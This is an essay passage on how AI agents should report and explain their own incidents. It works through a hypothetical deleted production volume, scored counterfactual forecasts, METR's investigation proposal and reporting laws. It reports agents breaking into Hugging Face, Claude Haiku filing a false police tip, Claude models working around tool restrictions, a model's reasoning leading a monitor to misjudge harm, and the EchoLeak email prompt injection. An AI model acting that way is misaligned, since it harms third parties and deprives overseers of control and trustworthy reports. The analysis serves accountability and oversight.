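The US Army has used a similar order since the mid-1970s in its after-action review, a debriefing that covers what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to improve. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the review for people judging an agent that played a strategy game. Every three decisions, the assessors first said what they thought should happen next. They then watched the game, described what had happened and explained why. They saw the agent's explanation only after that.

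Participants reported that the process helped them think logically about the agent, and some showed that its predictions were false. The two studies were qualitative, so they don't show that this order makes judgments more accurate. Still, an investigator can follow it with little effort by writing down a suspected cause from the log before opening the agent's account. Reading the account first might narrow the search.

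### An apology and an account

Here is the sort of message an agent might write about the deleted volume if nobody gave it a procedure:

> I am deeply sorry. I deleted your production volume because I was careless and rushing to finish. I knew I should verify before any destructive step, and I ignored that. If I had checked the label, this would not have happened. I take full responsibility, and I will be much more careful from now on.

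Readers can confirm the deletion from the log. The log could also show whether the context contained a rule about verifying, but not whether the agent "ignored" it. No record could confirm that the agent was hurried or careless. Replays could test the sentence about the label, although that sentence doesn't mention that the result depends on what the label said. The apology and the promise can't be checked because they don't name an action.

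Suppose that by the next morning an engineer has resampled the agent 100 times with each label in its context, and the company has audited its labels. Nobody has run a replay or opened the storage system's change history. The agent writes the account in the left-hand column.

| The account | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| At 14:32 I deleted volume data-2 (log entry 47). | The log, and the storage company's own request log |
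| The live service went down at 14:33, and I infer that it was using the volume. | Monitoring records and the service's configuration |
| I never read the volume's label. | Entries 1 to 46, which contain no command to inspect it |
| I treated data-2 as a leftover test copy, perhaps because an installer error named it (entry 38). | Resampled runs with that error removed |
| I could have inspected the label, asked you what the volume was for, or copied it to separate storage. | Tool definitions, permissions, and the time of the user's last message |
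| If I had inspected the label first, I estimate a 0.5 chance of losing the data: 0.1 if the label was accurate and 0.9 if it was out of date. | Replays from just before entry 47 |
| These figures rest on 100 resampled runs with each label, the label audit and the missing warning (entry 48). | The resampling records, the audit and the delete tool's error records |
| If I had copied the volume first, I estimate a 0.02 chance of losing the data, but the service would still have gone down. | Replays, and records of failed copies |
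| I have no basis for predicting what you would have answered. | The user's replies to similar questions, if any exist |
| I do not know what the label read, or whether anyone can recover the data. | The change history, and the storage company |
| I have changed nothing since entry 47. | Later entries in both logs |

The agent can add an apology, but it should come after the facts and shouldn't introduce new claims about causes.

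When the results arrive, the agent adds a correction: "The change history shows that the label read 'test'. I inspected the label first in 20 replays, and 18 of them lost the data. None of the 20 replays in which I copied the volume first lost it." The agent leaves its original forecasts in place so that readers can see how accurate they were.

### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast of 0.1 for the label check would have been wrong in 18 replays and right in two, in the sense that 18 lost the data. Its Brier score is:

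(18 × (0.1 − 1)² + 2 × (0.1 − 0)²) / 20 = 0.73

The table compares it with two other forecasts. The last column gives each forecast's expected score before anyone knew whether the label was accurate or out of date, when both were equally likely.

| Stated chance of loss after a check | What the agent assumed | Score on the 20 replays | Expected score beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The label was accurate | 0.73 | 0.41 |
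| 0.5 | Either was equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | The label was out of date | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The 0.5 in the account was the right overall forecast on the evidence available, even though 0.9 scored best this time. Over many incidents like this one, an agent that always forecast 0.9 without seeing the label would score 0.41 on average, no better than if it always forecast 0.1.

All 20 replays used the same label, so they tested what the agent does after reading "test" 20 times but tested its belief about the label's accuracy only once. To check whether beliefs of that kind are calibrated, the operator has to collect forecasts from many incidents. Testing the account's other conditional forecast, 0.1 for an accurate label, requires replays with the volume labeled "production".

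### Who should check it

The easiest checker to arrange is a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. It can confirm within minutes that entry 47 is a deletion and that no earlier entry shows the agent reading the label. It should see the log before the agent's explanation, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated and that Mythos 5 was therefore doing no real harm. The copy has had the same training as the agent, so its agreement about why the agent acted is weak evidence. It also can't find out what was on the label without access to the storage system.

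Developers and operators hold most of the evidence, including the logs, the exact model version and the means to run it again, but they may be in a hurry. Anthropic later explained that its July analysis of the cybersecurity incidents "was constrained due to our desire to disclose incidents in a timely manner". Its first search had missed some transcripts with internet access, and it noticed them in August only while assembling material for METR, an outside investigator. Anthropic therefore found the fourth incident by preparing for METR's investigation, before METR had reported anything.

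Haste is one problem, but Ezell and colleagues point out that developers also may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have little incentive to publish some of what they find.

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies track incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would first establish the scope of the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess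 whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing narrower early reports to give the public the basic facts.

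METR's questions include a counterfactual one, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question is about the model's tendencies, and researchers can study it by resampling. The Decoder's list contains no question about what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. The omission is understandable for a break-in, since the obvious alternative was not to break in. It would be more serious for a deleted volume with three plausible precautions of very different value, because the company most needs to know what each precaution would have changed.

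One deleted volume would not justify an outside investigation of that size. A fresh copy of the model could check the log references, an engineer from another team could run the replays, and the storage company could confirm the deletion from its own records.

### What late detection costs

All of this assumes somebody knows an incident has happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several cases that took much longer to discover. Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

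In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in a police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account.

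The police then found the tip in the website's records, listed as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The spam filter limited the harm. If it had let the tip through, detectives might have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone could correct it. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

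Logs can also be deleted if an incident goes undiscovered for a long time. Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days, more than twice the default 30-day retention period that Ezell and colleagues reported for its customers' data, though in this case the transcript survived.

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune mentions any warning from the model. It would not be surprising if there was none. Anthropic tentatively suggests that Haiku was producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, its reasoning would not have identified the submission as an incident. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. A model that treats a restriction as an obstacle is also unlikely to report working around it.

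The break-ins show the same gap. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, but that falls well short of reporting them. The early version of Opus 4.6 came closest to raising an alarm when it repeatedly tried to quit, and Anthropic did not find that transcript for seven months. US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the earlier incidents. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

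OpenAI was also slow to discover the attack. The Decoder reports that it realised its agents had attacked Hugging Face at least a week after their first problematic behaviour, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Monitoring is therefore still necessary even when agents give honest accounts.

### What developers and the law ask for

Developers' published norms cover admitting mistakes fairly well. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Claude should also report its own rogue behaviour to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked, and take ownership of mistakes without punishing itself, which rules out a grovelling apology. In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked a model that had broken a rule or done something surprising, even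 by accident, to be open about it and ideally give the user a way to undo it.

Neither company's document gives specific guidance on describing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The general rules about honesty and confidence would discourage an agent from stating flatly that a label check would have saved the data, but they contain no instruction to name the condition, give a probability or propose a test.

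Reporting laws apply to companies and mainly cover severe harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not the deleted volume. The report must contain the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A company could meet all four requirements without explaining why the incident happened or what would have prevented it.

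The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which commits companies that sign it to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and to include a root cause analysis. Calling something a root cause implies that the incident would not have happened without it, so these reports will contain counterfactuals even if nobody labels them as such. At the time, the EU had not described how companies should do the analysis or what information they should base it on. A company could therefore name a stale label as the root cause without testing what the agent does with an accurate one.

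The White House has also told AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Any of these regimes could fill the gap by adding a field where the company estimates the chance that each precaution the report recommends would have prevented the incident, and explains how it arrived at the estimate.

### Privacy and legal exposure

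A log detailed enough to check an account may contain customers' data, users' private messages and working credentials. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the incident report include a redacted log, the model version and basic facts about the tools, while the developer keeps the complete records for investigators who ask. If the account cites log entries by number, a reader who sees only the reference "entry 47" can still ask an investigator with full access whether that entry supports the sentence that cites it.

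Redaction makes an account harder for the public to check. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened but leave out the material that would show why the model complied. Anthropic similarly left the affected organisations out of its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the omission means outside readers have to rely on Anthropic and the organisations it notified.

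Lawyers may object to the forecasts in particular, because a court deciding whether an omission caused a loss may ask whether the loss was more likely than not avoidable, and the forecasts are evidence on that question. A company defending itself over the deleted volume would like to quote the 0.9 for a label check, which suggests that checking would hardly have helped, while the customer would quote the 0.02 for copying. This is a strong reason to require every admissible alternative in the account, since a company that could choose among them would be tempted to publish only the label check.

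In the United States, parties to a suit for damages over an aviation accident can use the factual reports of National Transportation Safety Board investigators as evidence, but not the Board's conclusions. This rule doesn't cover AI agents, though it offers a partial model. If an agent's log were open to the court and its predictions were protected, companies might be more willing to record predictions, but injured customers would lose useful evidence.

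### When a short account is enough

Replays are worth running if they could lead to a better decision that saves more than they cost. Suppose 60 replays of the volume deletion cost $600 and another loss like it would cost $50,000. Even a 2% chance that the results prevent one such loss is worth $1,000. The replays are easy to justify in this example because the company has to choose between requiring label checks and requiring copies.

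Most mistakes need only a short account. A few sentences are enough if the log clearly shows what happened, the harm is fully reversed, and nobody plans to act on a claim about an untried alternative. For example, the agent could write, "I overwrote the settings file at 10:05 (entry 12). I restored it from version control at 10:07 (entry 15), and the two versions match. No other file changed." If the file could be restored only because somebody happened to have a copy, the agent should write the longer account, since the next user may not have one.
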